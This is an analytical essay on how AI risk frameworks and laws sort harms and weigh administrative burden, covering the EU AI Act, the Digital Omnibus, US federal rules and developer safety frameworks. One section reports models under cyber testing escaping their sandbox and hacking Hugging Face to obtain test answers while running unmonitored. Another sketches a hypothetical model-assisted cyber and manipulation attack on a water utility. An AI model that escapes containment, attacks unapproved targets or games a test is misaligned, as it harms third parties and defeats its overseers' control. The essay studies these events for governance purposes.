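A comparison with a wider list would have revealed this gap about a year and a half before the Grok case. In mid-2024, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* identified non-consensual nudity as one of the least covered headings and called for more consistent industry standards. NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, also has a category for obscene, degrading and abusive content. Neither document required companies to act, and the political pressure came from the Grok case.

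The case also shows how the sorting principle affects how long a gap takes to fill. The AI Act bans AI by practice, so a harmful practice that nobody thought to list stays legal under the Act until legislators amend it. The Commission can add some high-risk uses by itself, but it cannot add a ban. Legislators moved within months this time because they were already considering a law to amend the Act. Otherwise, they would have had to start from a new proposal.

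### Hugging Face, the right category at the wrong stage

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had left off the safeguards it uses for released products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion.

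The incident is hard to classify. Nobody at OpenAI intended harm, which rules out misuse. Loss of control fits better, since the models went past the limits people had set. But hacking was their assigned task in the test, and they went wrong by hacking a target nobody had approved.

OpenAI did track the ability involved, under cybersecurity, so the main gap was in when safeguards were required. Below the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires them only for release and large-scale internal use, which doesn't include testing an unfinished model. OpenAI also never intended to release the prototype, so a requirement that began at release would never have applied to it.

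Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was its staff's use of models and its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped was running unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, as Axios pointed out. At that time a model under test could do little to anyone outside the company, but by 2026 the test itself had become dangerous.

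Extending the cybersecurity duties to earlier stages would have helped more than adding a category for tests that go wrong, and OpenAI has since moved towards covering those stages. From August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

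OpenAI's compliance framework has a similar limit. It applies to released models, but it applies to internal ones only in some cases, and only for risks that come from getting around oversight. It might therefore cover the Hugging Face incident but miss damage caused by an internal model whose overseers were watching and misunderstood what it was doing.

Reviewers can look for such gaps with a grid that has a row for each category and a column for each stage: training, testing, internal use and release. In each cell they write the duty that applies and the person responsible. OpenAI's cybersecurity row would have had an entry under release and very little under testing.

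### Following one scenario across the lines

Writing a scenario for each pair of categories can reveal combinations of harms that are missing from past incidents because nobody has tried them yet. This is manageable for the Code's four risks, which make six pairs, but the 24 MIT subdomains make 276, so a reviewer has to choose among them. The best candidates are pairs in which one harm makes the other easier to cause, such as cyber offence and manipulation.

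Suppose a group wants to cause panic in a city. It uses a model to break into the water company's customer alert system and sends a false warning that the water is poisoned. The model then writes thousands of posts in which fake residents say they feel ill. Finally, it helps a caller posing as a health official persuade the company's director to shut off the supply. The water is safe, but the shutoff leaves the city's hospitals without it for two days.

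| Part of the attack | Category | What a separate test would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the alert system | Cyber offence | Below the threshold, if the system is poorly protected and needs little skill |
| Thousands of false posts | Manipulation, on a large scale | Little, because each post looks harmless by itself |
| Persuading the director | Manipulation, of a decision-maker | A modest effect, because a sensible director would doubt an unexpected call |

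The last result would be the most misleading. A persuasion study would normally test the call on an ordinary day, when the director would probably hang up. In the scenario, the break-in has already changed what the director believes. The director has seen an alert from the company's own system and hundreds of reports of illness, so the same call is much more convincing.

An evaluator could measure the effect with an exercise in which experienced managers run an imaginary water company. Some would see only the false alert, some would get only the posts and the call, and some would face all three. If 10% shut off the water in the first group, 5% in the second and 60% in the third (these figures are invented), the combination would be far more dangerous than the separate results suggest. The evaluator could also test whether a simple precaution, such as confirming every alert through a second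 channel, would stop the attack.

Someone must also be responsible for running it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat it as a wider societal or regulatory issue. In the water scenario, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would then cover the break-in but not what followed. Google and signatories to the Code have to consider both halves, but they could assign each half to a different team. The simplest solution is to name one person who has to sign off on the combined scenario.

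### Whether a catch-all clause fills the gaps

A catch-all clause requires developers to consider serious risks that the named categories leave out. The Code of Practice includes one by requiring each signatory to compile a wider list of candidate risks. Google DeepMind's framework also allows for risks outside its named areas, though Google itself decides when one is serious enough to act on.

The Code's clause does not do very well on the three incident cases, which are a fair test of it. Emotional reliance seems to qualify as a candidate, since the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. But a candidate counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could leave out emotional reliance because people became attached to chatbots much weaker than today's. Non-consensual intimate images are also among the examples, but a company could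 leave them out on the same ground, because small image models that anyone can download also produce them.

The Hugging Face incident involved cyber offence and loss of control, which are already on the mandatory list, so no catch-all is needed to cover them. However, the Act's duties concern models that companies supply in the EU, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to supply to anyone. A clause that adds risks to the list would not extend those duties to models at that stage.

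Published frameworks also suggest that companies seldom use the freedom to add risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published five lists between them, and none names a risk that is clearly outside the Code's four. The closest is automated AI research, which is in all three companies' voluntary policies and which the Code partly counts as loss of control. If it is counted as a separate risk, the three voluntary policies name a risk outside the Code's four, but the two compliance frameworks still do not.

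Three companies are a small sample, and any of them may have considered other risks and rejected them privately. Requiring companies to publish the risks they rejected, with a one-sentence reason for each, would take little effort and would let outsiders tell which risks a company had examined and which nobody had thought about. Outsiders could also challenge weak reasons before an incident occurred.

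### The case for a short list

Many people who work on severe risks would object to filling these gaps. A safety committee has limited time, and if it has to review 24 reports before each release, it will read the one on biological weapons less carefully. Thresholds that can stop a release are also easier to defend when there are few of them. Common harms would cross such thresholds constantly, and a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to raise them. Society can learn from its mistakes with milder harms, as the EU did with deepfakes, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

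These are good reasons to keep the list of release-stopping categories short. *AIR 2024* argues that most taxonomies have too few categories, but its 314 entries are for describing and comparing risks, and are too many for a safety committee to work with.

The objection is a weaker reason to ignore everything else. "Learning from mistakes" meant that the AI Act banned sexualised images of real women and children only after such images had appeared, although a published list had shown the gap long before. A short list also doesn't guarantee that people watch the gravest risks closely. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking, which was on everyone's list, and OpenAI still missed the stage at which it happened.

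A framework can have a short list of risks that can stop a release and a longer list of everything that the three steps turn up. Each entry on the longer list would need only a named person, a routine test or a reason for not having one, and a review date. OpenAI already treats emotional reliance in nearly this way, with a regular test but no threshold. Each entry should also include a note of what would move it to the short list. OpenAI has done this for autonomous replication but not for emotional reliance.

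## Weighing the administrative burden

Even a list that requires only a named person and a review date takes up someone's time. Officials and companies often cite this burden when they merge, narrow or drop categories. It includes deciding which category a case belongs to, carrying out the category's duties, and reporting to several authorities. Merging two categories mainly makes cases easier to classify, while narrowing or dropping one reduces the duties to carry out.

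### An agency with 200 AI uses

Suppose an agency has 200 AI uses and two categories, like the old federal classes for rights and safety. If officials need 3 hours (an invented figure, like the other hours here) to decide whether a use belongs in a category, making two determinations for every use takes 1,200 hours, while making one would take 600. Thirty uses are covered, and the duties for each take 150 hours, or 4,500 hours for all 30. The agency also reports each covered use to three offices, at 4 hours per report.

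| Change | Hours before | Hours after | Hours saved | Uses that lose their safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the two labels into one | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | None |
| Narrow the definition so that 8 covered uses drop out | 4,500 | 3,300 | 1,200 | 8 |
| Send one shared report instead of three | 360 | 120 | 240 | None |

Narrowing the definition saves twice as much time as merging the labels, and dropping only four uses would match the merger. The difference between narrowing and merging is probably even larger, because an official who has just worked out how a system affects people's rights already knows what the system does and would need less than 3 hours to consider safety. Duties such as monitoring also recur every year, whereas officials mostly classify a use once.

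The balance is different for an agency with many uses and few risky ones. If only two of the 200 uses were covered, their duties would take 300 hours, and merging the labels would save 600 hours. A department like Health and Human Services, which flagged two of its more than 400 uses, might therefore gain more from a single label than the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The gap between 3 hours and 150 also puts pressure on officials to classify a use as not covered, since one convincing page explaining why saves the agency about four weeks of one person's work. The more work a category requires, the riskier it is to let people classify their own systems unchecked.

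### What the EU AI Act was expected to cost

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made the original cost estimates for the AI Act in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission while it was preparing its proposal. They broke each duty into tasks, took the time for each task from standard tables the German government uses, and checked the results with experts and companies. They then priced the high-risk duties for one AI product that had cost €170,000 to develop.

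The total came to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items were robustness and accuracy (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). Keeping records and providing information, the items closest to paperwork, made up 27% of the total. Most of the cost was therefore for making the product safer. Companies would do some of this work without a law, and they get faster with practice, so Renda and colleagues reduced their estimate for 2025 by around 36%, to about €18,700 per product.

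Certification adds to the cost. An outside examination of one product might cost €16,800 to €23,000. A company that needed a new quality management system (documented procedures for how it builds and checks its products) might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

These figures leave out most of the cost of classification. Renda and colleagues excluded outside legal advice because its cost varies so much between companies, but a vendor that can't tell whether its product is high-risk will probably ask a lawyer. They also had to guess what share of products would be high-risk. Using 10%, they estimated the cost to the global AI industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. If the cost rises in proportion to the share, the Commission's range of 5% to 15% gives a cost of €0.8 billion to €5 billion. The total therefore depends more on where the law draws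 the boundary of the category than on almost any saving on forms.

The best-known criticism, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, used the same study to reach a much higher number. It put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and at up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS, the think tank that had led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion seemed to come from applying the 17% to all AI investment, although most AI systems would not be high-risk. The 17% was also an upper limit, for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

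CEPS is clearly right about the €31 billion, but the figure for small businesses is harder to dismiss. It is roughly the top estimate for a new quality management system plus a year's maintenance, and a company without such a system would face a similar cost. According to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), a WIRED article that the think tank ITIF excerpts on its site, Commission staff left this cost out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI already had such systems. That is reasonable for an industry average but doesn't help a five-person start-up without one. Mueller said in the same article that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk, and both sides agree that it does.

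### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates much smaller savings from the AI measures, about €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted the AI proposals with changes and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

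| Proposal | Estimated saving per year | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | A lighter duty to support staff's understanding |
| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Let the EU's AI Office supervise more systems | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Adopted, with exceptions |
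| Simplify documents for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | €2.5 million | Several small-business measures now extend to them |
| Stop registering systems that leave the high-risk class | €148,500 | Registration kept, with a shorter form |

More than half of the total comes from the duty to train staff, which is unrelated to how the Act sorts systems. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies use AI and that complying would cost each of them €1,000. Legislators then kept a lighter version of the duty, so companies will save less than the estimate. Eunews (2025) reported a saving of at least €225 million a year from easing the rules for smaller companies, including those on technical documents. The documents account for only €2.5 million in the Commission's table, so the reported figure probably also includes the €222.75 million for training, which brings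 the sum to €225.25 million.

The estimated saving from the delay relies on a survey, with 44 responses, about what compliance would cost without agreed technical standards. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, and 40% gave no figure. Counting those 40% as expecting no increase gives the Commission's average of 34%, while leaving them out gives about 57%. The Commission may therefore have underestimated the saving, though the survey is too small to support much precision.

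Some duties, such as registration, cost companies little. A provider that takes its system out of the high-risk class must register it in a public EU database. The Commission expected this to take 2.5 hours at €40 an hour, or €100 per company, for at most 1,485 companies. Abolishing the duty would have saved that money, but the public could no longer have seen which systems had left the class. Legislators kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and removed two items from the form.

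The Commission's table omits the changes that affect the high-risk class most. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI in a regulated product is less likely to be high-risk if it only adds convenience or improves performance. They moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. They also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. The Commission estimated that this would help about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate how much they would save. If each needed a new system and saved a tenth of the lower cost estimate by Renda and colleagues, the total saving would be about €135 million. Extending the simplified system best addresses Mueller's complaint, and it leaves the definition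 of high-risk unchanged.

The Jacques Delors Centre called the projected savings the result of an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation". The Commission concedes that the delay could postpone the benefits for people's fundamental rights, but does not quantify this effect. It considers the delay proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. A shorter registration form is administrative simplification, but the delay changes the safeguards, since the rules won't protect a person whom a hiring tool rejects before they start in December 2027.

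The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a product already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Products intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Vendors of hiring tools now have 16 more months to release a product before the duties begin.

### Reporting to several authorities

For small companies, knowing which rules apply seems to be a bigger problem than duplicated work. When the European Commission asked a panel of them about the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules, and 13% didn't know which authority would supervise them. Only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated work. Clear examples of what is and isn't high-risk might help them more than a shorter list of categories.

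Larger companies are more likely to deal with several authorities at once. The new regulation reduces this burden for a company whose system runs on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office, rather than authorities in up to 27 countries, now supervises most such systems. The Commission estimates that national supervision would have required at least 117 staff, compared with 55 at the EU level. This is one of the safest ways to reduce the burden because it keeps all harm categories and company duties in place.

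Shared reports work only if authorities agree on what companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" in a proposed AI framework could cause the same problem as a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. A developer that operates under several laws may have to classify one event several times, with a deadline for each, and merging its own harm categories would not reduce that work.

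The reports may overlap more in their contents than in their definitions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compare Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports with the reports that California's law and the EU Code of Practice require. They find the information broadly consistent. If they are right, a company could collect its evidence once and use it in all three reports.

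### Whether burden explains the federal merger

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the April 2025 memos promises to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" on federal use of AI and presents this as a break with the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". About the merger of the two labels, it says only that the single category will "track AI use cases that require heightened due diligence". The White House therefore gives burden as a reason for the policy as a whole, but never says that having two labels was a burden.

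Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that the merged system would probably be much easier for agencies "because you're only having to make one determination". This is the clearest statement of how the merger would reduce agencies' work. The prediction is sensible, but it comes from outside the government and isn't evidence of why officials chose the merger.

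Better evidence comes from the work that agencies couldn't finish under the old rules. Werner (2024), in *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, reports that OMB gave 206 AI uses an extra year to comply. Agencies had flagged 227 uses as affecting rights or safety at that point, so if all the extensions went to flagged uses, about nine in ten flagged uses got one. An agency could get an extension even if it was missing only one practice. Agencies cited difficulties with independent evaluations, emerging risks and impact assessments, among other things.

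All of these are duties, and none involves choosing between two labels. This fits the worked example, but it is weaker support than it looks because the extensions were for carrying out safeguards. An agency that struggled with classification had no reason to mention it when applying for an extension.

The list of difficulties is more useful for explaining which duties OMB removed. If OMB had mainly wanted to relieve agencies, it would have started by cutting independent evaluations and impact assessments, but it kept both. It deleted the duties to notify people after an adverse decision, offer opt-outs and compare results across demographic groups. Opt-outs may have been hard to provide, since many uses still lacked them in 2024. Telling someone that AI led to a decision is easier, often requiring only a sentence in a letter that the agency has to send anyway.

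Politics explains this pattern better than the hours of work involved. The demographic comparison resembles the material on diversity that the administration later asked NIST to cut from its risk framework. Agencies often lack data on the race or disability of the people they serve, which is a practical argument against the comparison, but the fact sheet doesn't include it. The political and workload explanations also overlap, because an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly will see more safeguards as unnecessary.

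Most likely, administrative burden was a real reason for using a single label, and political priorities determined which protections were removed at the same time. OMB's drafts, or agencies' comments on them, could prove this wrong. So could time records showing that notices and demographic comparisons took far more work than they appear to.

### Why two developers keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, but they gave different reasons for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company wants to keep the policy focused on its central measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic uses separate documents where the law requires more or something different. OpenAI says its second framework applies the relevant parts of its approach to specific legal obligations,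 while the *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

A GovAI researcher disagrees in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), calling the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcoming Google's decision to keep one document. Google's clearer structure also makes it easier to see how the company puts some of its legal obligations into practice. With two documents, an outsider has to work out which thresholds apply to a model, and the company can weaken the voluntary document while the legal one stays the same.

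Anthropic has reasons for keeping separate documents despite the added work. Its policy and California's law define catastrophic risk very differently, so a single document would have to use its most important term in two senses. Anthropic also wants its voluntary policy to keep up with best practice, and a company might become reluctant to experiment with a text that had to remain acceptable to regulators in both California and Brussels.

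Keeping a second document adds work, but it makes each document more focused and lets a company revise one without reopening the other. There may also be a legal reason that neither company gives. Anthropic praises California's law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their commitments later. Under such a law, a cautious lawyer would advise putting in the legal document only what the company is certain it can do. This is a guess about motive, but it would explain why the more ambitious promises stay in the voluntary document.

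Dhiman proposes reducing the burden with one library of controls and evidence that serves every framework. Organisations that handle each framework separately tend to end up with duplicated controls and separate risk registers. The legal obligations still differ, and meeting a voluntary standard doesn't prove compliance with a law. Under this approach, developers would run each test once and cite it in both documents, with a one-page table of where the thresholds differ. That would answer most of the GovAI objection without forcing a merger.

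### Rival explanations for the developers' lists

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Measurability is another possible reason, as it was for OpenAI. Anthropic may also have seen no need to list the risks twice, because its legal compliance framework, published two months earlier, already covered them. Administrative burden is the weakest explanation, because Anthropic still has to assess these risks for that framework and so saved little testing by removing them from the policy.

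Cost explains Anthropic's duties more than its categories. Anthropic says that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue, the least careful companies could set the pace. It therefore turned its most demanding security measures from commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Security against the most capable attackers is expensive, but no company would fall behind because of the expense if every competitor had to pay it.

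Williams and Freund report a second justification. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. An official with a 150-hour list of duties has the same incentive. Anthropic responded by making the duties lighter. It could instead have kept the duties and removed the incentive by letting someone who isn't burdened by the duties decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

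Google's merger of misalignment with AI research looks least like an attempt to save work. The GovAI post presumes that Google combined them because the threats are similar and need similar safeguards. Google also increased its workload in the same revision by adding two capability levels, each with its own assessment, and raising its security standard for misuse.

OpenAI's entry tests suggest that it kept categories based on measurability and severity. It published the tests together with those categories, so they are better evidence of its reasons than an explanation given after criticism. But a company can also use published criteria to justify a decision it made for other reasons. One check is whether OpenAI follows its framework when the result is inconvenient, as it did when it put Astra under its Critical-level rules.

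### Who bears the cost when a category goes

Estimates of administrative burden usually count the hours of the people who have duties. The Commission's table has lines for businesses and public authorities but none for job applicants or patients. A UK government evidence report had already criticised the 2021 study for covering only compliance costs and leaving out effects on consumers' trust and the prices they pay.

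In the worked example, the agency saves 1,200 hours by dropping eight uses. Suppose the safeguards would have prevented wrong decisions about 40 people's benefits, and each person now spends 30 hours getting the decision corrected. Together they spend as many hours as the agency saved, and they are probably less able to absorb the extra work than the agency is. Nobody knows how many errors such safeguards prevent. An agency that wants to narrow a definition could estimate the number from complaints and appeals about the uses it plans to drop.

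Dropping a category can also move the work to other companies and increase the total. The EU Code dropped discrimination from its mandatory list partly because other laws cover it, and this change leaves much of the testing to companies that build on a model. If the model's developer could test for dialect bias in 500 hours, but 200 vendors each spend 20 hours testing for it instead, the total rises to 4,000 hours. The vendors may still be unable to fix what they find. With only three vendors, the total would be 60 hours, and leaving the testing to them would make sense.

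Relief for small companies has a similar drawback. California's law exempts smaller developers, and the EU gives small vendors simpler procedures, so every harm keeps its category while the companies least able to pay for compliance do less. But an applicant doesn't know how many people work for the company whose software rejected them. Simpler record-keeping at that company would barely affect the applicant, whereas a simplified bias test could lose them the job.
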